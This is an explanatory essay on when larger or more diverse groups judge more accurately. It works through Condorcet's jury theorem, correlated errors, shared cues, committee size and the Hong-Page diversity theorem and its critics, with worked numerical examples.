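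The same arithmetic makes larger groups less accurate when individual accuracy is below one half. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, the majority in a group of 11 is right with probability 0.247, and in a group of 101 with probability 0.021. The theorem therefore gives a reason to trust a crowd on a question only if its members are individually more likely to be right than wrong.

Real groups also contain people of unequal ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority in a very large group is still almost certain to be right if members are competent on average, but accuracy no longer has to rise with each added member. Three experts who are each right 80 percent of the time have a majority accuracy of 0.896. Adding two people with an accuracy of 0.55 lowers this to 0.847, while adding two with an accuracy of 0.7 raises it to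 0.908. Less able members can thus improve a group if they are not too much weaker than the others. People in a large, anonymous group may also feel less responsible and put less effort into getting the answer right.

The assumption of independence is the most problematic. A secret ballot, like Galton's separate cards, prevents copying but not the other causes of correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a hot or noisy room among these causes. When jurors share evidence, one juror's error makes it more likely that the evidence was misleading, and hence that the others were wrong too.

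### Correlated errors and effective group size

The cost of such correlation is easiest to calculate for averages. Suppose that n judges estimate a quantity and that their errors average out to zero in the long run. Each judge's error has variance s², which is its average squared size, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors then has n terms of s², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², two for each pair of judges. To get the average, one divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

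error variance of the average = s²[n + n(n − 1)r]/n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r stays where it is. Independent judges would have an error variance of s² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective group size:

effective group size = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten judges count as 2.7 independent ones and a thousand count as 3.3. No group with that correlation can count as more than 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this equivalence between many dependent sources and a few independent ones, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

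An organiser can therefore gain more by reducing the correlation between judges than by recruiting more of them. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3 independent judges, while a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to fewer than that. The models of diversity cover how differences between members might reduce the correlation.

The formula leaves out errors that all judges share on every occasion, like the butcher's 50 pounds in the ox example. Adding judges cannot remove such errors, but under these assumptions it never makes an average less accurate in expectation. An extra judge can, however, make a majority vote less accurate.

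### Shared and private cues

In *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, Kao and Couzin (2014) modelled groups that vote using two sources of information. They had animals in mind, such as fish choosing between two feeding places, but the model also fits people. For example, villagers might vote on whether a river is about to flood. Some look at the water beside their own houses, a private cue that gives each of them a separate, imperfect impression. The others all listen to the same radio forecast, a shared cue, so they are all right or all wrong together.

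Suppose each villager uses the private cue with probability 0.6 and the shared cue otherwise. The private cue is right 70 percent of the time and the shared cue 55 percent of the time. A single villager is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.64.

In a very large village, chance plays almost no part in how the votes divide. About 42 percent of the villagers (0.6 × 0.7) vote correctly using private information, whether or not the radio forecast is right. If the forecast is right, its listeners raise the correct share to 82 percent. If it is wrong, the correct share stays at 42 percent and the majority is wrong. The village is therefore right exactly when the forecast is right, which is 55 percent of the time. It does worse than one villager alone because the forecast decides the outcome of every vote, even though only 40 percent of villagers use it.

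More generally, let p be the share of voters who use the private cue and q its reliability. A very large group can overcome a wrong shared cue only if the voters who follow a correct private cue form a majority, which requires pq > 1/2, or p > 1/(2q). More than 71 percent of voters must therefore use the private cue when q is 0.7, and more than 91 percent when q is 0.55.

When the condition fails, some limited group size is best. In the example it is seven, with an accuracy of 0.686. As the group grows from one person to seven, the majority's accuracy rises from 0.82 to 0.977 when the forecast is right and falls from 0.42 to 0.329 when it is wrong. Up to seven people, the gains outweigh the losses. Beyond that, accuracy can barely improve when the forecast is right, but it can still fall from about one in three towards zero when the forecast is wrong. With 51 people, overall accuracy is about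 0.61. Kao and Couzin attribute the advantage of small groups to noise, which sometimes puts the people with good private information in the majority in a group of seven but almost never does in a group of seven thousand.

It is harder to say how common such situations are. Kao and Couzin found that accuracy rises steadily with group size in only 31 percent of the possible combinations of reliabilities and voting habits. The figure is 50 percent if voters always follow the more reliable cue, 18 percent if they use each cue in proportion to its reliability, and zero if they pick a cue at random. These percentages weight every combination equally, but nobody knows how often each one occurs in nature or in government.

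Kao and Couzin's other model has a single cue whose reliability rises or falls for everyone at once, as when a current disturbs a smell in the water. Groups do steadily better as they grow in a third of cases. In most of the rest, a lone individual does best, and groups of moderate size seldom do. When Kao and Couzin combined the two kinds of correlation, increasing group size was certain to help in only 7.6 percent of cases.

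The apparent reversal does not refute Condorcet's theorem. In *Majority rules*, a review of how people weigh majority opinion, Mercier and Morin (2019) judge that it probably comes from informational dependence, which the theorem assumes is absent. Either way, the number of people who agree is a poor guide to the truth when many of them rely on the same source.

### Easy questions and surprisingly hard ones

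Large groups can also be less accurate than smaller ones when members share no cue. *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* (Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, 2015) considers committees that face many questions over their lifetime. Most questions are easy, meaning that the average member is more likely to be right than wrong. A few are deceptive, and most members get them wrong, as happens with elections that end in an upset. Nobody can tell beforehand which kind the next question will be.

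A committee's average accuracy is the average of its accuracy on easy and hard questions, weighted by the share of each. Suppose that 70 percent of the questions are easy, with an individual accuracy of 0.85, and 30 percent are hard, with an individual accuracy of 0.4. One person scores 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.715. A majority of five is right on 97.3 percent of the easy questions and 31.7 percent of the hard ones, which gives 0.777. A majority of seven scores 0.778. A huge crowd gets almost every easy question right and almost every hard one wrong, so it scores about 0.70, less than one person.

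The reason is that members are further above one half on the easy questions than they are below it on the hard ones. The further individual accuracy is from one half, the fewer votes it takes to make the majority's answer nearly certain. As a committee grows, its accuracy therefore rises quickly to its ceiling on easy questions and falls slowly towards zero on hard ones, so its overall accuracy peaks at an intermediate size. Galesic (2017), in the lecture slides *Social learning strategies*, calls task environments of this kind "friendly". In an "unfriendly" one, a large group can be the best choice. If members scored 0.6 on the easy questions and 0.1 on the hard ones, one person would average 0.45 and a huge crowd 0.70, because individuals are already so bad at the hard questions that a crowd can do only slightly worse.

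Galesic uses data from four fields to argue that real environments are friendly. Individual accuracy was 0.88 on easy questions and 0.34 on hard ones for election forecasts, 0.81 and 0.41 in medicine, 0.86 and 0.43 in economics, and 0.86 and 0.38 for general knowledge. She concludes that teams of five to nine can match or beat larger ones where surprising mistakes are possible. She also notes that many real committees are small, with usually 5 to 12 members on central bank boards and 6 to 15 on juries in most countries. These sizes fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because small committees are also cheaper and easier to run.

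The result has limits that matter for policy. A statement by the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, recommends about five to seven randomly chosen members, but only for choices between distinct answers, such as which diagnosis fits a patient. For estimates of a quantity, Galesic accepts that a larger, diverse crowd has a smaller error. The model also gives every question equal weight. Suppose a mistake on a hard question does ten times as much harm as a mistake on an easy one. The weighted score is then 0.485 for one person and 0.463 for a majority of three, both below the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin. A good average record is therefore little reassurance if the hard questions are the dangerous ones.

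### One body of evidence

The two-cue model and the mixed-task model use the same arithmetic. The flood example is a mixed task in which 55 percent of occasions are easy, with an individual accuracy of 0.82, and 45 percent are hard, with an individual accuracy of 0.42. In both models, voters who are right more than half the time overall are right less than half the time under certain conditions. A larger group makes the majority more likely to be wrong under those conditions and more likely to be right otherwise.

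The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this pattern is hard to avoid. To treat votes as independent, one has to consider separately each set of conditions that affects all voters, such as whether the witnesses are honest. Under some of those conditions, the witnesses lie convincingly and fool most jurors. One can plausibly assume independence within each set of conditions, or competence across all of them, but almost never both when the cases are grouped the same way.

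Part of Condorcet's conclusion holds under a weaker assumption. Group accuracy still rises with size if individual accuracy is above one half by any given margin at least as often as it is below one half by the same margin. Suppose that individual accuracy is 0.6 on 70 percent of occasions and 0.4 on the other 30 percent. One person is right 54 percent of the time, 11 people are right 60 percent of the time, and larger groups approach 70 percent. They do not approach certainty, because a very large group is almost always wrong when individual accuracy is 0.4. The examples based on Kao and Couzin and on Galesic do not meet the weaker assumption. The flood example has occasions with an accuracy of 0.42 but none with 0.58, and the committee example has some at 0.4 but none at 0.6.

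Members of expert panels often share the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2002) model this case in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. The truth produces a single body of evidence and jurors differ only in how they interpret it, whereas in the classical theorem each juror receives a separate signal about the defendant's guilt. For example, if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, every juror sees the same hair, and adding jurors does not help explain how it got there. Dietrich and List define competence as a better-than-even chance of interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would, though that observer does not know the truth either.

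Under these assumptions, a jury's verdict approaches the ideal reading of the evidence as the jury grows. Its probability of being right therefore approaches, but cannot exceed, the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose that the evidence points the right way nine times in ten and that each juror reads it as the ideal observer would with probability 0.7. One juror is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. A jury of 11 reaches 0.837, and a jury of 101 reaches 0.90, the limit. When the evidence is misleading, a jury of 11 is wrong 92 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single juror.

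| Probability that the majority is right | 1 voter | 5 | 7 | 11 | 101 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet, individual accuracy 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.753 | 0.979 | 1 |
| Condorcet, individual accuracy 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.317 | 0.290 | 0.247 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Private and shared cues (the flood example) | 0.640 | 0.685 | 0.686 | 0.678 | 0.574 | 0.55 |
| Easy and hard questions (the committee example) | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.706 | 0.70 |
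| One body of evidence, right nine times in ten | 0.660 | 0.770 | 0.799 | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.90 |

Shared evidence doesn't by itself make a large group worse than a small one. In the last row of the table, extra jurors help up to a point, after which they make no difference. This result assumes that jurors read misleading evidence as consistently as they read good evidence. If misleading evidence is usually more ambiguous, so that fewer jurors fall for it, the numbers can match those in the committee example, in which case seven jurors would do better than 101.

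### Subgroups

A group that is large for other reasons may still be able to vote like a small one. In *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, Kao and Couzin (2019) modelled groups in which each subgroup takes a majority vote and the majority of subgroups then decides the outcome. This discards information because the minority votes within each subgroup don't count in the final decision. For example, if nine voters are split into three subgroups of three, four voters can decide the outcome by winning two subgroups by two votes to one.

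When voters are independent, the lost information makes the group less accurate. Nine independent voters with an accuracy of 0.6 are right with probability 0.733 if they vote together and 0.716 if they vote in three groups of three, which is about as accurate as seven or eight voting together. Kao and Couzin use this comparison to define the effective group size for votes as the number of independent voters who would match the structured group's accuracy under simple majority rule.

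When some voters share a cue, losing information can help a group because it makes the group behave like a smaller one. In one of Kao and Couzin's simulations, 51 members had a private cue with a reliability of 0.65 and a shared cue with a reliability of 0.5, and 60 percent of them followed the private cue. The best size for an unstructured group was five. Splitting the 51 into one block of 45 and six single members made them perform like an unstructured group of about 18. If subgroups must be equal in size, the best number is roughly the square root of the membership, which here means about seven groups of seven. The same division is close to the worst possible when voters are independent.

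An organiser would therefore need to know how much the members' information overlaps before deciding whether to split them up. Even so, in that simulation the 51 members, split into subgroups, did worse than a single committee of five would have. Subgroups make sense for a body that has to be large anyway, for instance to represent different regions, but for accuracy alone it would be simpler to appoint fewer people.

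### Opinion exchange and stalemates

Letting members influence each other before they decide has a different effect. In *The wisdom of stalemates*, Winklmayr, Kao and colleagues (2020) simulated groups in which each member was linked to about five others. One member at a time adopted the majority view among those neighbours, until the whole group agreed or nobody wanted to change. If the group was still divided when nobody wanted to change, it made no decision.

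Among the groups that reached agreement, accuracy was higher than under a simple majority vote, and it again rose with size where a shared cue had made large groups unreliable. This is because groups, especially large ones, agree only if opinion is lopsided at the start. In the flood example, 82 percent of the villagers start out correct when the forecast is right, which is lopsided enough. When the forecast is wrong, only 58 percent start out wrong, so the village is much more likely to reach a stalemate, which prevents many mistaken decisions.

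A voting rule could achieve something similar without any discussion. If a very large village acted only when at least 60 percent of its people agreed, it would be right every time it acted. But it would fail to decide whenever the forecast was wrong, which is 45 percent of the time. Winklmayr and colleagues leave stalemates out when they calculate accuracy, and their main results assume that a stalemate does almost no harm. That assumption is reasonable for small fish, which can stay hidden in the weeds until they agree where to feed. But villagers who can't agree whether to evacuate have in effect chosen to stay. Such a rule is therefore much better suited to decisions where waiting is safe, such as whether to approve a risky experiment, than to decisions where waiting is dangerous.

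### Agents who wait for one another

In most of these models, everyone votes at once. In *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes* (Bate, Pilgrim and Mann, 2026), each agent chooses when to decide. Agents collect noisy private information over time and commit to a choice as soon as they are confident enough. At the paper's confidence threshold, an agent alone is right about 73 percent of the time. In a group, everyone sees the first agent commit, and those already leaning the same way follow at once. The rest learn from who followed and who held back, which may set off further waves of decisions.

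Agents in groups decided faster and more accurately than lone agents. The average agent's accuracy rose to about 78 percent in groups of seven to ten and 80 percent in groups of 15, so modest groups achieved much of the possible gain. The majority's accuracy kept rising with group size, but the average agent's accuracy peaked at a finite size and then fell towards the level of an infinitely large group, about 87 percent. In a larger group, the first agent decides sooner, when the others have gathered less evidence of their own. If that first decision is wrong, more of the others are still leaning the wrong way by chance, and they follow it. Under the standard settings, only groups of more than about 200 did better than an infinite one, so the peak does not support using small committees.

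In 45 percent of the groups of three, at least one agent was still undecided after the waves had ended. In larger groups, too, the undecided agents typically made up slightly more than half of the members, and they went back to collecting information. The next of them to commit was right about 73 percent of the time in the smallest groups but only about 65 percent of the time in larger ones. The hold-outs in a large group have similar leanings, and the first to commit tends to be the one with the most extreme view. A chairman who treats the first firm opinion after a long deadlock as a breakthrough may be relying on the least reliable opinion so far. Each agent's private information is independent in the model, so a shared source of error would be an additional problem.

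### Votes in layers

*An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (Wang, Su and Plotkin, 2026) examines what kinds of problem a vote can solve. For example, a plant might be safe if two valves are both open or both shut, and dangerous if they differ. A person who can see only one valve learns nothing about whether the plant is safe. Adding up the opinions of a thousand such people doesn't help, because a simple vote gives each valve's position a fixed weight for or against danger, while the danger depends on the combination. Wang and colleagues call such problems non-linear, and proved that a population voting in a single step cannot solve them, whatever rewards its members receive.

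A population can vote in two layers, with each group reaching a verdict and the majority of groups deciding the outcome. In the simulations, about 10,000 individuals each observed one factor and gave an opinion, and over many rounds they copied the more successful members of their own group. With 101 groups, the population was 92 to 97 percent accurate on four two-factor test problems, three of which were non-linear. Accuracy fell as the number of factors grew.

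For a fixed population, an intermediate number of groups did best on non-linear problems. One big group casts only a single vote. Thousands of pairs also fail, because each pair has too little variety for its members to find a good strategy by copying each other. A population needs variety of opinion within its groups and variety between their verdicts, but it can't maximize both. On linear problems, where each factor counts for or against, a single group was slightly better. Subgroups therefore help here by letting the population represent combinations of factors, whereas in Kao and Couzin's model they help by reducing the influence of a shared cue.

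The layers worked only with the right incentives. The successful scheme rewarded individuals for countering the population's errors, and only when their opinion could change their group's verdict. Rewarding people for their own accuracy fails even on linear problems, because everyone ends up watching the single most informative factor. This is a warning for anyone who hires experts on their individual track records. But the population learned by finding out after each round whether it had been right. An institution that forecasts floods or harvests might learn this way, but one that deals with a catastrophe no society has yet experienced would have to learn on other problems and hope that the structure carried over.

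### A rare threat that all experts study from the same data

Suppose a panel has to judge whether an unfamiliar virus could cause a pandemic, and every member works from the same few dozen case reports. Condorcet's independence assumption fails, since a testing error in those reports would mislead all of them. In the published version of their paper, Dietrich and List (2004) say that many expert panels do share a body of evidence. Their weaker assumption, that members read the evidence independently of one another, is more realistic if members write down their judgements before they talk. It is still doubtful if the panellists all trained in the same methods, because a flaw in those methods would affect every reading.

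On this view, a panel of moderate size can extract most of the information in the data, and after that only new evidence will help. A second laboratory or a separate surveillance network could make the panel more accurate, provided that it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test on one patient. Something unusual in the patient's body could make all the tests unreliable, even though they look independent.

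Without a past record, nobody can check the assumption that members are right more often than not. Even if it holds overall, it can fail for the real threats. Suppose that one alarm in a hundred is real, and that each expert recognises a real threat with probability 0.4 and dismisses a false alarm with probability 0.95. A single expert is then right about 94 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 experts who err independently is right 99 percent of the time. But the majority catches only 2 percent of the real threats, compared with 40 percent for the single expert.

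In this example, the panel has the information it needs, but majority rule fails to use it. About 40 of the 101 experts would raise the alarm over a real threat and about 5 over a false one, so a rule that required only 20 alarms would get nearly every case right. The choice of threshold can matter far more than the number of experts. However, lowering the threshold helps only to the extent that the experts err independently. If the case reports make a dangerous virus look harmless to all of them, fewer than 20 may raise the alarm.

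The findings in favour of five or seven members don't directly apply to the many panels that give a probability instead of voting yes or no. If such a panel averages its members' estimates, then under the assumptions of the correlated-error formula, extra members don't make the average less accurate, but they soon add little. With a correlation of 0.3, the first ten experts provide an effective group size of 2.7 out of a possible 3.3, and the next 990 add only 0.6.

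## Mathematical models of diversity

An obvious way to reduce correlated errors is to recruit people who think differently. Advocates of this approach often cite a mathematical identity about averaged guesses and a theorem about teams that search for a solution together. Both are sound, though the theorem needs a small correction, but neither shows that a diverse group will generally beat a more able one.

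### The diversity prediction identity

Suppose that n people guess a quantity whose true value is t. Let gᵢ be the guess of person i, and c the average of all the guesses. Each person's error then has two parts, the gap between the guess and the crowd's average and the gap between that average and the truth:

gᵢ − t = (gᵢ − c) + (c − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(gᵢ − t)² = (gᵢ − c)² + 2(gᵢ − c)(c − t) + (c − t)²

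The middle term disappears when one averages over all n people, because the guesses above c exactly balance those below it. Rearranging the rest gives the identity:

(c − t)² = average of (gᵢ − t)² − average of (gᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the crowd's average guess equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses, which here measures diversity. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 110 and 130. Their average is 110, so the crowd's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. The guesses lie 20, 0 and 20 away from their own average, so their variance is 266.7, and 100 = 366.7 − 266.7.

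The identity holds for any set of guesses, however people arrived at them. Since a variance cannot be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average member's, which is a form of weak synergy. Adding diversity does not always lower the crowd's error, because a new member changes both the variance and the average individual squared error. If a fourth person guesses 170, the variance rises from 266.7 to 875, but the average individual squared error rises more, from 366.7 to 1,500, so the crowd's squared error increases from 100 to 625. If the fourth person guesses 70 instead, both terms equal 500 and the crowd is exactly right.

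Both newcomers add diversity, and both are less accurate than the first three people were on average. The guess of 70 helps because it is too low, while the first three were too high on average. Any fourth guess between 30 and 110 would have brought the average closer to the truth, but a guess of 111 would have moved it slightly further away.

Landemore, an advocate of open democracy, has written that one more unit of diversity reduces a crowd's error as much as one more unit of average ability. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that this would follow only if diversity or average ability could change while the other stayed fixed, but both depend on the same guesses. For instance, the guesses can have a variance of 875 only if the average individual squared error is at least 875.

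However, Romaniega goes too far in claiming that more diversity never lowers the average individual squared error, which he calls the largest error a crowd could make. If two people both guess 130 when the truth is 100, their diversity, measured by the variance of their guesses, is zero and their average squared error is 900. If they guess 90 and 110 instead, the variance rises to 100 and the average squared error falls to 100. The identity alone does not establish whether more diversity makes a crowd more accurate, because the effect of adding a person depends on how their error relates to the errors already in the group.

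### A team that searches in turns

In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a simulation in which a random team of problem solvers beat a team of the best ones. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation on a loop of 2,000 points. Each point is a possible answer to a problem, and its height, a random number from 1 to 100, is how good that answer is. A solver searches using three different step lengths between 1 and 12 in a fixed order, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with the rule (4, 12, 5) that starts at point 112 checks point 116 and moves there if it is higher. It then does the same with the point 12 places ahead of its current position, then with the point 5 places ahead, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher point.

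The solvers in a team take turns. The first climbs as high as it can, the next starts from there, and they continue until none can find a higher point. Grim and colleagues compared teams of nine random solvers with teams of the nine solvers that scored highest alone. Over 1,000 landscapes, the random teams reached an average height of 94.82 and the teams of the best reached 92.53. The random team won in 97.6 percent of the runs, though its advantage was only about 2 percent. The best solvers tended to use the same step lengths and so got stuck in the same places. On one landscape, all nine of the best solvers used step lengths of 4 and 12.

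### The theorem and its conditions

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain this result. Romaniega gives a small example that meets its conditions, and one can picture it as three engineers improving a flood barrier. Designs A, B, C and D are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Engineer 1 can turn A into B and C into D, engineer 2 can turn B into C, and engineer 3 can turn A into B. Working alone, engineer 1 averages 75 points across the four possible starting designs, and the others average 68.75 each. Engineers 1 and 2 together always reach D, because engineer 2 can improve B, where engineer 1 gets stuck. Two copies of engineer 1 still average 75, since both get stuck at B.

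The theorem states that, under the conditions below, there is some team size and pool size for which a random team outperforms an equally large team of the best solvers in the pool.

| Condition in plain words | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| Everyone ranks the solutions in the same way, and one solution is best | Gives the team a shared direction and a single goal |
| No two solutions are equally good | Makes every change an improvement, given that nobody makes a solution worse |
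| No solver ever makes a solution worse | Keeps the team from going backwards |
| No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point | Ensures that even the best solver sometimes fails |
| From every solution except the best, at least one solver can move | Ensures that a team with every kind of solver never gets stuck too early |
| Solvers take turns, and a second turn in a row achieves nothing | Makes any number of copies of one solver equivalent to a single copy |
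| One solver has a higher average score than all the others | Makes the top of a large pool consist of copies of that solver |
| Each solver has unlimited copies, and the team and the pool can be as large as necessary | Lets the random team include every kind of solver, while the team of the best has only one kind |

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson illustrates the proof with a die. If there are six kinds of solver, one for each face, and number 1 is the best, fifty throws select the random team, which has a more than 99.9 percent chance of including all six kinds. A team with all six always reaches the best solution, because every other solution can be improved by some member and the number of solutions is finite. Another 10,000 throws create the pool from which the best fifty solvers are chosen. Number 1 comes up about 1,667 times, so all fifty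 are copies of number 1. Together they do no better than one copy, which sometimes fails.

### Objections to the proof

Thompson showed that the theorem was false as published, because Hong and Page had left out the condition that rules out ties. Suppose designs B and C are equally good, and one engineer turns B into C while another turns C into B. Someone can always change the design, as the published condition requires, but a team that reaches B or C can never get to D, the best design.

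Daniel Kuehn replied, in a passage that Romaniega quotes, that shoppers who like apples and oranges equally still make it to the cashier, so a simple tie-breaking rule would solve the problem. Romaniega answers that the engineers are stuck because they don't know how to get from either design to D, not because they can't choose between B and C. He is right, but the theorem is easy to repair by requiring that, from every solution except the best, at least one solver can find a strictly better one. Hong and Page had described their condition in roughly these words, so the mistake was in their formal statement and does little harm to the idea behind it.

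Thompson also calls the corrected theorem trivial because it compares a team assumed to always succeed with a solver assumed to sometimes fail. Romaniega agrees, and proves the main point in a few lines without copies or random draws. The theorem's proof is still valid, but its conclusion adds little to its assumptions.

People with complementary skills can outperform a better individual without that person's help. In Romaniega's example, engineers 2 and 3 together improve A and B as far as C, which gives them an average of 81.25, compared with 75 for engineer 1. This contradicts Romaniega's claim that no team without engineer 1 can outperform engineer 1. The critics therefore go too far when they suggest that the random team wins only because it includes the best solver.

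### Objections to its application

Hong and Page applied their result to an organisation that tests 1,000 job applicants and can hire either the 20 with the highest scores or 20 at random. Romaniega objects that the theorem does not cover this choice, because the top 20 applicants are different people, whereas the theorem's best team consists of copies of a single solver. The theorem also assumes that extra copies are useless. Thompson remarks that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, but ten people probably would not.

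The simulation does compare different solvers, but the theorem can't explain its result because the theorem's conditions rarely hold in the simulated landscapes. Thompson points out that a solver at the second-highest point can improve only by stepping directly to the highest. With 2,000 points and steps of up to 20, as in her version, the highest point is within reach in only about 1 percent of landscapes. In the rest, every possible solver gets stuck at the second-highest point. The case for diverse teams therefore depends on the simulation, and critics disagree about why the random teams won.

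Thompson credits randomness, which often improves algorithms. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure and found that they did worse than the median random team. That measure counts the positions in which two search rules differ, so (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they use the same three steps. The philosopher Daniel Singer defends diversity as the explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) and calls for clearer ways to measure it. He suggests coverage, which is how much of the available range of search methods a team's members have between them.

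Thompson's own data support Singer. She published the rules used by one random team and one team of the best solvers, each with ten members. The random team used 19 of the 20 possible step lengths, while the best team used only 10. The difference looks much smaller by Hong and Page's measure, on which the random team scores 131 and the best team 120, out of a possible 135.

Grim and colleagues make the more damaging objection that the "best" solvers in the simulation are merely lucky. Because the heights are random, a rule that works well on one landscape is no more likely than any other to work on the next. The steps 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the best rules on one landscape and in none of the best rules on the next two. An expert, by contrast, can be expected to do well on new problems of the same kind. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar heights, success on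 one landscape began to predict success on another, and teams of experts typically beat more diverse teams.

This greatly limits where the original result applies, since most organisations hire experts in fields where past success helps predict future success. The result may still apply to some unprecedented dangers. If an epidemiologist's record gives no evidence of whether her methods suit an engineered virus, her high rank may be partly luck, as it was for the best solvers in the simulation.

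### Landemore's argument for democracy

Cremer and Kemp rely on Landemore when they argue that democratic groups judge better. Landemore argues that nobody can tell in advance whose ideas a society will need, because nobody knows which problems it will face in the coming decades. She takes from Hong and Page the claim that cognitive diversity matters more to a group than its members' ability, and argues that the simplest way to get diversity is to include everyone. Where that is impractical, she would choose citizens by lot. She concludes that inclusive deliberation followed by a majority vote should produce better decisions than rule by a few experts.

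Romaniega objects that the theorem does not support the second step. Landemore describes it as showing that a random group beats "a bunch of Einsteins", but the theorem assumes that any number of Einsteins performs no better than one. She also argues that an additional uninformed voice can at worst delay a good decision, because deliberation filters out bad ideas. This holds in the theorem only because it assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, whereas a persuasive but mistaken member of a real assembly can make its decision worse.

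According to Romaniega, Landemore also contradicts herself. The theorem's conditions imply that a large enough random team always finds and agrees on the best solution, yet she accepts that real deliberation rarely ends in unanimity. The theorem also requires everyone to rank the solutions in the same way, but citizens who disagree about how to weigh liberty against safety rank them differently. Much of politics concerns such disagreements.

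Romaniega proved a rival theorem, in which an able team outperforms a more diverse one, to show how much depends on the assumptions. His diverse team has a member who makes one solution worse, and a discussion ends in deadlock if one member reverses another's change. This team sometimes fails, while the less diverse team, whose members never make a solution worse, always succeeds. The rival theorem is as contrived as the original, and Romaniega claims no social relevance for it. The able team also depends on complementary skills, because each imperfect solution needs some member who can improve it, and the diverse team might fail only very rarely. But if a small change in the assumptions reverses the ranking, the original theorem cannot establish that democracies decide better than experts.

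In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, Barrett (2025) concedes that the theorem does not literally apply to real democracies and that diversity "doesn't really trump ability". But he thinks critics have wrongly dismissed a useful mechanism he calls baton-passing, in which one person takes a solution as far as she can and someone with different knowledge carries it further. Barrett argues that this can happen even in bargaining between people who do not share values. For instance, two governments negotiating laboratory inspections might each find changes to the draft treaty that help one side without harming the other.

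Baton-passing is a more modest and more plausible basis for including many people. It works only if the group can recognise an improvement when someone proposes it. Engineers can test a new barrier design in a tank, but a committee revising a plan for an unprecedented pandemic may hand the plan from member to member many times without knowing whether it is getting better.

### Why the theorem fails for two options

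Many decisions about catastrophic risk are choices between two options, such as whether or not to evacuate a city, or whether or not to approve an experiment. The economist John Weymark proved in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) that the Hong-Page conditions cannot all hold when there are only two options.

The theorem's conditions cannot all hold when the only options are right and wrong. No solver makes a solution worse, so every solver who starts at the right option stays there. But each solver must also fail from at least one starting point, which can only be the wrong option. Every solver who starts at the wrong option therefore stays there, which contradicts the condition that at least one can move on from it. Landemore's argument from the theorem thus provides no support for the yes-or-no votes with which many assemblies end. Researchers have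 had to build different models to find out whether diversity helps with such decisions.

### Voters who follow an opinion leader

*When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) models a vote on two or more options, one of which is correct. Each voter copies an outside opinion leader, such as a famous commentator, with probability f, and otherwise relies on private judgement. Private judgement is more likely to support the correct option than any given wrong one, by an average margin d. Karge calls a group more diverse if f is lower and more competent if d is higher.

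The worst case is a leader who backs a wrong option. The correct option then gains an expected lead of (1 − f)d over that option from the independent voters and loses f because of the followers, which leaves (1 − f)d − f. If d is 0.5 and f is 0.2, the lead is 0.2. Raising d by 0.1 increases the lead to 0.28, whereas lowering f by 0.1 increases it to 0.35. In general, lowering f by an amount e does at least as much good as raising d by an amount k if

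e ≥ k(1 − f)/(1 + d)

In this example, reducing the probability of copying by just over 5 percentage points has the same effect as raising competence by 10 points. Greater independence helps in two ways, because a voter who stops following a mistaken leader no longer supports the wrong option and may support the correct one.

In this model, voters who all ignore the leader count as diverse even if they think alike, so the result mainly confirms the value of independent errors. Karge compares the accuracy that each group can guarantee in the worst case, which may differ from its actual accuracy. If the leader is usually right and the voters are barely better than chance, copying the leader could make the group more accurate most of the time.

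### Experts who read the same sources

*Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* (Duijf, 2026) models small groups that talk before choosing between two options. Each member consults a few sources, such as newspapers or measuring instruments, and each source points to the correct option with some probability. The experts are the members with the most reliable sources. They tend to consult the same few sources, so a team of experts has little diversity.

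Two of Duijf's examples show the trade-off. In both, 18 sources are available, and each of three team members consults three of them, adopts their majority view, and then votes. In the first, four sources are right 60 percent of the time and the rest 59 percent. An expert who consults three of these four is right with probability 0.648. A team of three such experts has the same probability of being right, because they share just four sources. Three people who consult nine different sources, each right 59 percent of the time, are individually slightly less accurate, at 0.634, but reach 0.696 as a team.

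If the four best sources are instead right 90 percent of the time and the others only 50 percent, the expert team is right with probability 0.972. A team whose members share no sources, and each consult one good source and two useless ones, is right with probability only 0.784. Diverse teams are therefore more accurate than expert teams when the sources are about equally good, but less accurate when a few sources are far better than the rest.

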